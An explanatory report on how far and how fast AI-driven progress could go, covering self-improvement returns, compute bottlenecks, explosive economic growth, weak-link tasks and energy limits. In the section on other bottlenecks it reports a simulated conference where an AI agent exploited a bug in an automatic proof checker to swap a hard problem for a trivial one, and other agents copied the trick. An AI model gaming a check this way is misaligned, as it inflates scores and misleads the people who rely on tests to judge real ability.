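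Critics replied that an agent can control a system without predicting it far ahead. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, lets it come to rest and takes aim again, which removes the accumulated uncertainty. A broom balanced upright on one hand is not chaotic in the strict sense, but its tilt also grows exponentially, doubling about every fifth of a second. To predict which way an unattended broom will be leaning after ten seconds, an observer would need to know its starting angle to about one part in 10¹⁵. But a child can keep it upright for a minute by watching it and moving a hand a few times a second.

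The critics are right about control, but the controller has to measure and correct the system before the error grows too large, and it needs a way to push the system. A pinball player has flippers, but nobody has a way to push a hurricane. In principle a tiny push could be enough, since its effect grows as e^(λt), as the error does. But to choose the right push, the controller has to know where the system would go without it. A push smaller than the measurement error will change the outcome, but nobody can tell in which direction.

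Plans that depend on a long chain of events happening exactly as predicted are unreliable for any agent, however intelligent. A plan can still work if it allows for corrections along the way or succeeds under many different outcomes. For example, a farmer who stores enough water for a dry year does not need to know when it will rain.

### How long experiments take

Measurements also take time. Heat can speed up some chemical tests. By a common rule of thumb, reactions go twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a plastic part kept 40 °C above normal ages ten years in seven and a half months. But the extra heat can start reactions that would never happen in normal use. Biological processes can't be sped up nearly as much. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, human cells in a dish take about a day, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. Running a thousand such experiments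 at once gives more results but doesn't make the first one arrive any sooner.

Simulation can replace an experiment only where it is accurate and fast enough. The most direct method calculates the motion of every atom in steps of about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating one second of a cell's life this way takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, and each step depends on the result of the last. Even if each step took only a microsecond, the simulation would take about 16 years, and adding more chips would not help once communication between chips determined the time per step.

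Useful simulations have to skip most of that detail. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a folded protein without simulating how it folds. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No comparable collection exists for the side effects of a new kind of molecule. An AI could still save a great deal of time by ruling out bad candidates early and designing experiments that reveal more.

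Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is an example of what AI can and cannot yet speed up. The company used AI to find the drug, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. By its own account, Insilico went from identifying a biological target to starting the first trial in people, around the start of 2022, in less than 30 months. In September 2026, it announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The human trials and the review would then have taken about eight years. If AI had found the drug and completed the laboratory tests in a single day, the whole process would have been only about a quarter shorter.

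Part of the delay comes from the disease itself. Without treatment, patients lose very roughly 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year. Suppose a drug halves that loss, and that changes in lung capacity vary between patients with a standard deviation s of 300 millilitres. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference d between treated and untreated patients, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, a trial needs about 21s²/d² patients in each group. After a year, d is 100 millilitres, so the trial needs about 190 patients per group. After three months, d is only 25 millilitres, and if the variation stays the same, the trial needs about 3,000 per group. Finishing in a quarter of the time would take 16 times as many patients, who are hard to find when the disease is rare. A three-month trial would also miss any side effect that takes two years to appear, however many patients it enrolled.

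Trials can go much faster when the result shows up quickly. Moderna first tested its COVID-19 vaccine in people in March 2020, and the US regulator authorised it that December. The company prepared later trials while earlier ones were still running, and so many people were catching the virus that the difference between the vaccine and the placebo was clear within months. AI could speed up trials for slow diseases by finding an early sign in the blood or on a scan that reliably predicts the later outcome. But researchers can't show that the sign is reliable until they have followed some patients through to the outcome.

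## How far could AI that improves AI go before it meets a limit?

AI research needs experiments too, but most of them run on computers, so AI can speed them up far more than it can speed up a drug trial. Forethought describes three feedback loops through which AI could help build better AI. It could write better software, including training methods and synthetic data, design more efficient chips, and, together with robots, build more chips. Each loop would produce more or better AI for the next round of work.

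In March 2025 Forethought estimated how far each loop could raise effective compute before it reached a physical limit, setting aside regulation and other human constraints:

| Source of improvement | Calculation | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match human learning, about 7 beyond it | 12 | 12 |
| Chip design | From 10¹³ FLOP/J to the Landauer limit | 6 | 18 |
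| Chip production, energy on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, all the Sun's energy | Another billionfold | 9 | 32 |

If AI improved only software, the limit would be the 12 in the first row. The 18 also requires factories to make new kinds of chips, and the 23 and 32 require vastly more factories. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and Forethought supposed that this share could rise to between 10% and 30%. (It rounded 6.5 down to 6 for chip design and 5.5 down to 5 for production. Without rounding, the total on Earth would be 24.)

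Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions. The figure for energy on Earth is probably more than ten times too high, because waste heat becomes dangerous once energy use rises about a hundredfold.

### How much better could software get?

The software figure is the least certain of these estimates. Forethought starts by estimating that the human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. It expected a future model it called GPT-6 to need 10²⁹ FLOP of training. If that model were only as capable as a person, the brain would be learning with 100,000 times less computation.

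Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and evolution is a blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used only 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute than the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than five. The true gap is larger for skills at which such models are still worse than people, and smaller for those at which they are better. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure also leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain.

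Nobody has measured how much room for improvement there is beyond the brain. Taken literally, the midpoint estimate means that developers could train a model equal to this GPT-6 with 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under two minutes. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have 29 million parameters and take up 58 megabytes. A model that small could not store nearly as much as a large model knows, although it could look facts up. The estimate could still be right if the best methods help only in very large training runs, but then the gain would depend on having enough chips.

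A more cautious estimate would count three orders of magnitude from software, two from conventional chips and four from energy on Earth. The total is nine, far below 23 but still a billionfold increase. If growth continued at its recent rate of about tenfold a year, AI would reach that limit in nine years.

### When does progress speed up?

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can do twice as much research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each one tends to take more work than the last. The return to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

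With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six months. Without a ceiling, efficiency would become infinite after 3.4 years. With Forethought's ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude, a trillionfold gain, efficiency would reach the ceiling at almost the same time. A ceiling at a thousandfold gain would end the growth only about six weeks sooner.

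With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. After ten years, efficiency would be 11 times its starting level. Reaching a ceiling at a thousandfold gain would take 1,023 years, so the ceiling would make no practical difference.

| Return r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a trillionfold gain |
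|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 | 1 trillion |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

These figures don't include any slowdown before the ceiling. Improvements would probably become harder to find as AI approached it, so the last few doublings would take longer.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove a general version of the threshold. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, where a is a positive constant and p is above one, it becomes infinite in finite time. If it grows at a rate of at most aI^p, with p at or below one, it cannot become infinite in finite time. (In the table's model, p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above one exactly when r is.) They also show that limits on power and data transfer can rule out infinite growth, though this would still allow very large finite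 growth, such as a trillionfold increase.

The pace of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero length, however much each one achieves. Ord considers this very unlikely. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Improvements from the shortest rounds would probably run out quickly, because those rounds leave the model itself unchanged.

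If no doubling can take less than a month in the example with r = 2, the first eight doublings still take 3.2 years, but the other 32 now take 2.7 years, so efficiency reaches the trillionfold ceiling after 5.9 years. Growth speeds up at first, then continues at a steady exponential rate and finally levels off.

### What AI research agents can do

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that were estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, which runs finished models.

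If these tasks were a fair sample of all research and the agents' successes took up no human time, researchers would still have to do 54% of their work themselves. They could then work at most 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. The real gain is probably smaller, because people have to choose the tasks and check the results.

Agents still need more help with longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required human intervention, and that the agents did little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also increased substantially, so the agents may not be the main reason.

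In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The most useful evidence would be AI's effect on whole research projects, but there are only rough estimates of that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites surveys in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive and Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

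### Is the return above one?

Tadepalli's central estimate of the return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of one, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in this model only if the return for capability also exceeds one. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new kinds of tasks, the tasks left to people slow research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

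Both returns exceeded one in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast software efficiency has been improving. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest improvement, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. In the table's simple model, a return of 1.07 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain only from ten years to eight, so even a return just above one would not produce a sudden explosion.

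Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the return to research by the amount that better software improves a model and the amount that a better model adds to research. If the product of the three is above 1, progress accelerates without extra chips or people. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, which makes the return to research about 1.

On those assumptions, AI's improvement of AI can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive between the two releases, productivity rose by only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough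 to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger.

That conclusion could change with different growth estimates. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return is about 2.1, the threshold drops to roughly 7% per point, and the 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

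### Does research need more chips?

All these models can fail if AI research needs large experiments, since extra AI researchers would then have to wait for chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. More thinking can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits overall progress.

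Suppose researchers and compute matter equally at the start, and the number of AI researchers then grows a thousandfold while compute for experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, research output grows about 330-fold. If it is 0.5, output less than doubles, and if it is zero, output doesn't grow.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. They used staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute to examine how each company's mix of staff and chips changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

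They got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Researchers can replace compute |
| Experiments nearly as large as the leading models | −0.10, in effect zero | Researchers cannot replace experiments |

As compute became cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests compute could replace staff. But the leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they needed them.

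We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

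If the elasticity is below one, software progress can keep accelerating without more hardware only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that even a fixed team of people would make progress faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. AI could get around the bottleneck mainly by learning more from small experiments. If it could reliably predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas.

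Better methods may also need larger training runs before they help, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. They also point out that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvements.

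### Slower loops and sceptics

AI could also speed up its own improvement by raising economic output. In a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, some of the extra income buys chips and data, which improve AI further. Progress accelerates if the combined strength of these feedback loops exceeds 1, even if each loop is weaker than that. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and chip and data loops that add 0.4 would total 1.1. However, a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so this acceleration would be much slower than one from software alone.

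Others doubt that returns can stay high for long. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues examined the returns to research in several fields. According to Whitfill and Wu, Erdil's team found that returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence was imperfect and mixed.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI with sorting algorithms. BubbleSort, from 1956, takes about n² steps to sort n items. QuickSort, from 1959, usually takes about n log n, which is tens of thousands of times fewer for a million items. Later methods have brought only small gains. Software can thus approach its limit within a few years. But mathematicians have proved that sorting by comparing items cannot take fewer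 than about n log n steps in general, and nobody has proved that today's methods for training AI are close to a similar limit. One commenter agreed that AI's growth would follow an S-curve, but expected it to level off far above human ability.

### The other bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, with possible ways around each:

| Bottleneck | Possible way around it |
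|---|---|
| Training data run out | Synthetic data, simulations, learning from interaction |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New designs, which AI could help to find |
| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| Models cannot form new concepts | Large groups of AI systems, learning from raw data |
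| Nobody can reliably test superhuman systems | Tests that AI writes, AI help for human judges |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | Commercial and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these limits would stop progress and which would only slow it. Research can get much harder over time. Sustaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. But they accept that the extra researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

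The return to research, r, can be above one even when research gets harder. Transistor counts doubled roughly 20 times in the four decades after 1970, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. By that measure, r for chip research was around five. Chip design could therefore be the stronger loop, but each round takes years because factories have to make the new chips.

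Testing may be harder to automate. A system that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell whether a change helped, and strong systems find flaws in their tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. In a self-improvement loop, a flaw like this could make test scores rise quickly while real ability stayed the same.

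## How far and how fast can economic output grow?

AI that can do most kinds of work could speed up both AI research and the wider economy. World output grows about 3% a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would double every 2.6 years.

Growth has sped up before. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Two accelerations are too few to predict a third, but they are a reason not to assume that the present rate is fixed.

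### When output can buy workers

An economy can add machines faster than it can add workers. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less output because there are too few workers to run them all. If AI and robots could do the workers' jobs, the economy could use its output to build more of them as well as other machines, and these would produce more output to invest.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe such an economy with the production function

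Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, as would happen if we built an exact copy of every factory and office.

Some of the output also pays for research, which raises A. Erdil and Besiroglu take their estimate of the return to research from the US economy, where doubling research spending eventually multiplies A by about 2^0.32, a gain of 25%. If K and research spending both double, output rises by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32). When that factor is above two, output grows more than the investment that produced it, and the next round of investment can be larger still. Growth therefore keeps speeding up if

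β + 0.32 > 1

When investment doubles, output rises 2.5-fold if β = 1 but only 1.9-fold if β = 0.6, in which case growth slows down. Machines and buildings alone have a β of about 0.3, which is why economic growth is not explosive today. AI that could replace workers would bring β close to 1.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in β can overturn such forecasts. In a model without research, growth fades if β is slightly below 1 and explodes if it is slightly above. Adding research makes the forecasts much less fragile, because growth can then explode with β as low as 0.68. But land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot increase would lower β, so the objection is right that the result depends on how much those inputs matter.

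Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that building AI workers could bring explosive growth without any new technology. At 2023 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Investing 20% of output would then be enough for growth of 30% a year. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices halve about every two and a half years, so that cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

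### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why growth might not explode even if AI could do most work, and estimate the chance that each would prevent it:

| Objection | Their reply | Chance of preventing explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Profits and rivalry would undermine the rules, as they undermined England's ban on exporting machinery | 10–33% |
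| Land, energy or other fixed inputs run short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth would still surge near the end | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Automating most tasks would still raise output greatly | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP (gross domestic product) have been small | 10–33% |
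| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without it | 1–10% |
| People prefer things made or done by people | The preference would have to cover a large share of spending | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace workers in general | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | They are too distant to matter this century | 1–10% |

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives. Adding up the chances in the table would overstate the obstacles, because several objections depend on the same uncertain quantity, which is how well things machines make can substitute for things they can't make.

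### Tasks that hold back the rest

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many hours of work to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Factory goods had become far cheaper, so a growing share of spending went to work that had not become more productive. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Charles Jones (2025) puts it. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI and asked how continued automation could fit with the steady growth of the past century. If tasks depend on one another, an economy can automate nearly all of them and still grow slowly.

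Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the unimproved tasks weak links. They derive how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that initially goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and tasks combine like the stages of a journey. If a ten-hour trip consists of nine hours of driving and one hour of walking, an infinitely fast car would cut it to one hour, making it ten times faster. Likewise, infinite productivity in tasks that take up 90% of spending raises output only tenfold.

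| Elasticity σ | Software, 2% of spending | Half of all paid labour, 33% | 90% of spending | 99% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01× | 1.2× | 2.7× | 7.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.02× | 1.5× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.8 | 1.08× | 5.1× | 10,000× | 100 million× |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The bottom rows are for infinite productivity, which no technology has, so they exaggerate how much the elasticity matters. If tasks that take up 90% of spending became 100 times as productive, output would rise 9-fold at σ = 0.5, 46-fold at σ = 0.8 and 63-fold at σ = 1.

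The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their present job. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and equipment move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If a tenth of the tasks still need people, each of those can have ten times as many workers, and at σ = 0.5 output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. This assumes that people can switch jobs freely, but an accountant cannot quickly retrain as a surgeon. It is therefore better to treat the two results as a range, with the lower figure applying in the first years and the higher one after people have retrained.

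The elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite studies of the US with estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. Those studies measure substitution between capital and labour, while this formula uses substitution between tasks. Firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour appear easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The right value for this formula is probably towards the lower end of that range or below it.

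### How quickly could the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth with a model in which automation yields new ideas, and the ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

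These March 2026 figures are preliminary and rest on shaky data. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to the same dispute about weak links.

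They disagree less about what would happen if the weak links disappeared. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise expect most of the gain to come near the end of automation. Suppose σ is 0.5, nobody changes jobs, and each year machines take over tasks worth another 1% of the original spending, doing them at almost no cost. Output then takes 50 years to double, growing by an average of 1.4% a year. Between years 90 and 99, it rises tenfold, or 29% a year.

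### Output so far

Software is the best place to look for weak links, because AI already does much of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

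People still had to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity between AI's output and this later human work at 0.25, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in the first three months after release. They say little about the quality of the software and leave out programs that companies write for themselves, where AI's effect could be larger.

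In the wider economy, most of the visible effect comes from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small partly because most of the money is spent on imports. According to the New York Fed (2026), six large AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025, and their demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs.

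Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that faster US productivity growth in 2025 marks the start of a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI begins to raise productivity. One good year is weak evidence for this, because productivity growth also varies when hiring slows or demand changes. Slow growth today is not strong evidence against a later explosion in growth either. In the example with σ = 0.5, an economy that had automated a fifth of its tasks would have grown by only 25% in 20 years.

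### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Once machines can do all the work, how fast physical production grows depends on how quickly they can make more machines. Suppose a stock of machines worth $1 million produces $900,000 of new machines a year, while $100,000 worth wears out. The stock then grows at 80% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about ten months.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds that, with the production methods of 2017, economic output could double about once a year if machines replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it could. An economy has hundreds of industries, and each one's growth depends on supplies from others. Steelmakers need electricity, power stations need turbines, and turbine makers need steel. Binder combines official US tables of what each industry buys from the others with data on the equipment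 each one owns, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system can grow.

Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* gives the calculation in detail and also tests a case in which robots and computing cost ten times as much. The doubling time in that case is just over two years if factories keep their current hours.

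Other assumptions give a range from weeks to years. In an early growth model by Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, machine intelligence raises growth to about 40% a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* assumes industries can drop offices and other things only human workers need, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and fewer machines. A commenter there proposed building everything at a fifth of its normal size, because small machines finish many jobs sooner.

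| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hanson's growth model | 2 years |
| Present methods, with solar or nuclear power instead of fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 |
| Present methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Present methods, everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| Best existing or older methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Machines at a fifth of normal size | 5 weeks |

The five-week figure is a rough guess that nobody has tested against data for whole industries. Some processes, such as heating materials in ovens, do not speed up in proportion as the equipment shrinks. The one-year figure has much better support because it is based on production methods that already work. But it depends on robots that can do every industrial job, which do not exist yet.

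Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new machines take time τ to start working, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gτ), where a is the growth rate without delays. With a = 0.8 a year, an average delay of three months lengthens the doubling time from ten months to twelve, and a delay of two years lengthens it to 22. With the two-year delay, machines twice as productive would shorten the doubling time only to 15 months.

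Advanced chips may be a serious bottleneck. A commenter on Part 1 of the series argued that chip production was the most likely one. The author replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment, but had not studied them in detail. Even a small share could limit output if nothing can replace the chips, and a new advanced chip factory now takes four to five years to build. Simpler chips could run some machines, but perhaps not the AI that directs them.

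An industrial explosion would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and many things that factories don't need. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

### Minerals, land and energy

Minerals would slow this growth only slightly. Part 1 estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of metal. This would cut the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Oil is scarcer. With present methods, building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, so industry would have to switch to electricity or synthetic fuel.

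Erdil and Besiroglu point out that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow about 70-fold. They also allow for a thousandfold increase in energy use, but waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot after about a hundredfold increase.

A hundredfold increase leaves room for explosive growth, but an economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in less than seven years unless it used energy more efficiently or moved industry into space.

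Binder's doubling times measure physical output, not GDP. If physical goods make up a third of spending and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of them raises the total value of output by only half. Factories could double their production every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because the price of their goods would fall close to zero and people would spend their money on whatever remained scarce. For a country worried about a rival's weapons production, physical output would matter more than GDP.

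### Can value keep growing on a fixed supply of energy?

The physicist Tom Murphy argues that economic growth has to end some time after energy use stops growing. If output kept rising while the energy supply stayed fixed and cheap, energy's share of spending would shrink toward zero, until one rich person could buy the whole supply. But people need energy to live and to produce anything, so its price would rise long before that and keep energy from becoming a negligible part of the economy.

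The weak-link formula can quantify this argument. If energy accounts for 5% of spending, its supply is fixed, and everything else becomes infinitely abundant, output can rise at most 20-fold at σ = 0.5. That would take about 150 years at 2% annual growth. At σ = 0.8, the limit is 160,000-fold. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well other things can replace energy.

Economists often reply that value need not be material. A good novel takes no more paper than a bad one, and a better medicine may take less energy to make than the one it replaces. Better technology can also get more from each joule. Conventional chips could still do roughly a hundred times as much computing with the same electricity. Such gains raise the limit on output enough that, for the next century or two, a fixed energy supply need not mean a fixed economy.

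Hanson has argued that the value people can get from each atom must also have a limit, which would constrain growth over much longer periods. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by 10⁸⁶. Even if people could use every atom in the observable universe, each one would have to provide about a million times as much value as today's world economy. Even a purely digital good has to exist in some computer and reach someone's mind. A finite amount of matter and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so for any fixed set of tastes, one of those states is the best.

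Official statistics mainly compare each year with the one before, so they could keep recording growth as people's tastes changed, even if nobody's life improved. Apart from growth of that kind, growth at today's rate has to end. When it ends depends on how much value people can get from a joule or an atom, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

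## How can a scenario with limits be modelled?

A forecaster who doesn't know the final ceiling on growth can still work out which limit would come first under stated assumptions:

1. Name the outcome as a quantity with a date, such as the effective compute of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2036.
2. List the inputs it needs.
3. Give each input a present value, a growth rate and a ceiling.
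4. Link the inputs. Multiply them if each makes the others more productive, take the smallest if none can replace another, or use an elasticity of substitution for cases in between.
5. Calculate when each ceiling or bottleneck starts to slow growth.
6. Vary the uncertain values, first one at a time and then together.

### A worked example

The effective compute that AI chips deliver each second is the product of three factors:

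effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP/J × power in watts

If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it now equals about 50 million H100s. Colossus 2 draws 0.63 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the world's AI chips draw about 30 gigawatts and perform 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J, including the power for cooling. (The true power draw is probably somewhat higher, because older chips are less efficient.)

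Genewein and colleagues use growth of 3× a year for software. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips grows 2.5× a year. This is the product of a gain of about 1.4× in energy efficiency and an increase of 1.8× in electrical power.

The ceilings are much less certain. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, lets software improve between 50-fold and 100-million-fold from its level in early 2025. The default is 10,000-fold, although the explanation given for it uses 100,000-fold. At 3× a year, software has already improved ninefold since then, which leaves about sixfold for a low ceiling based on GATE's minimum and 1,000-fold for a middle one based on its default. The high ceiling is Forethought's figure of a trillionfold.

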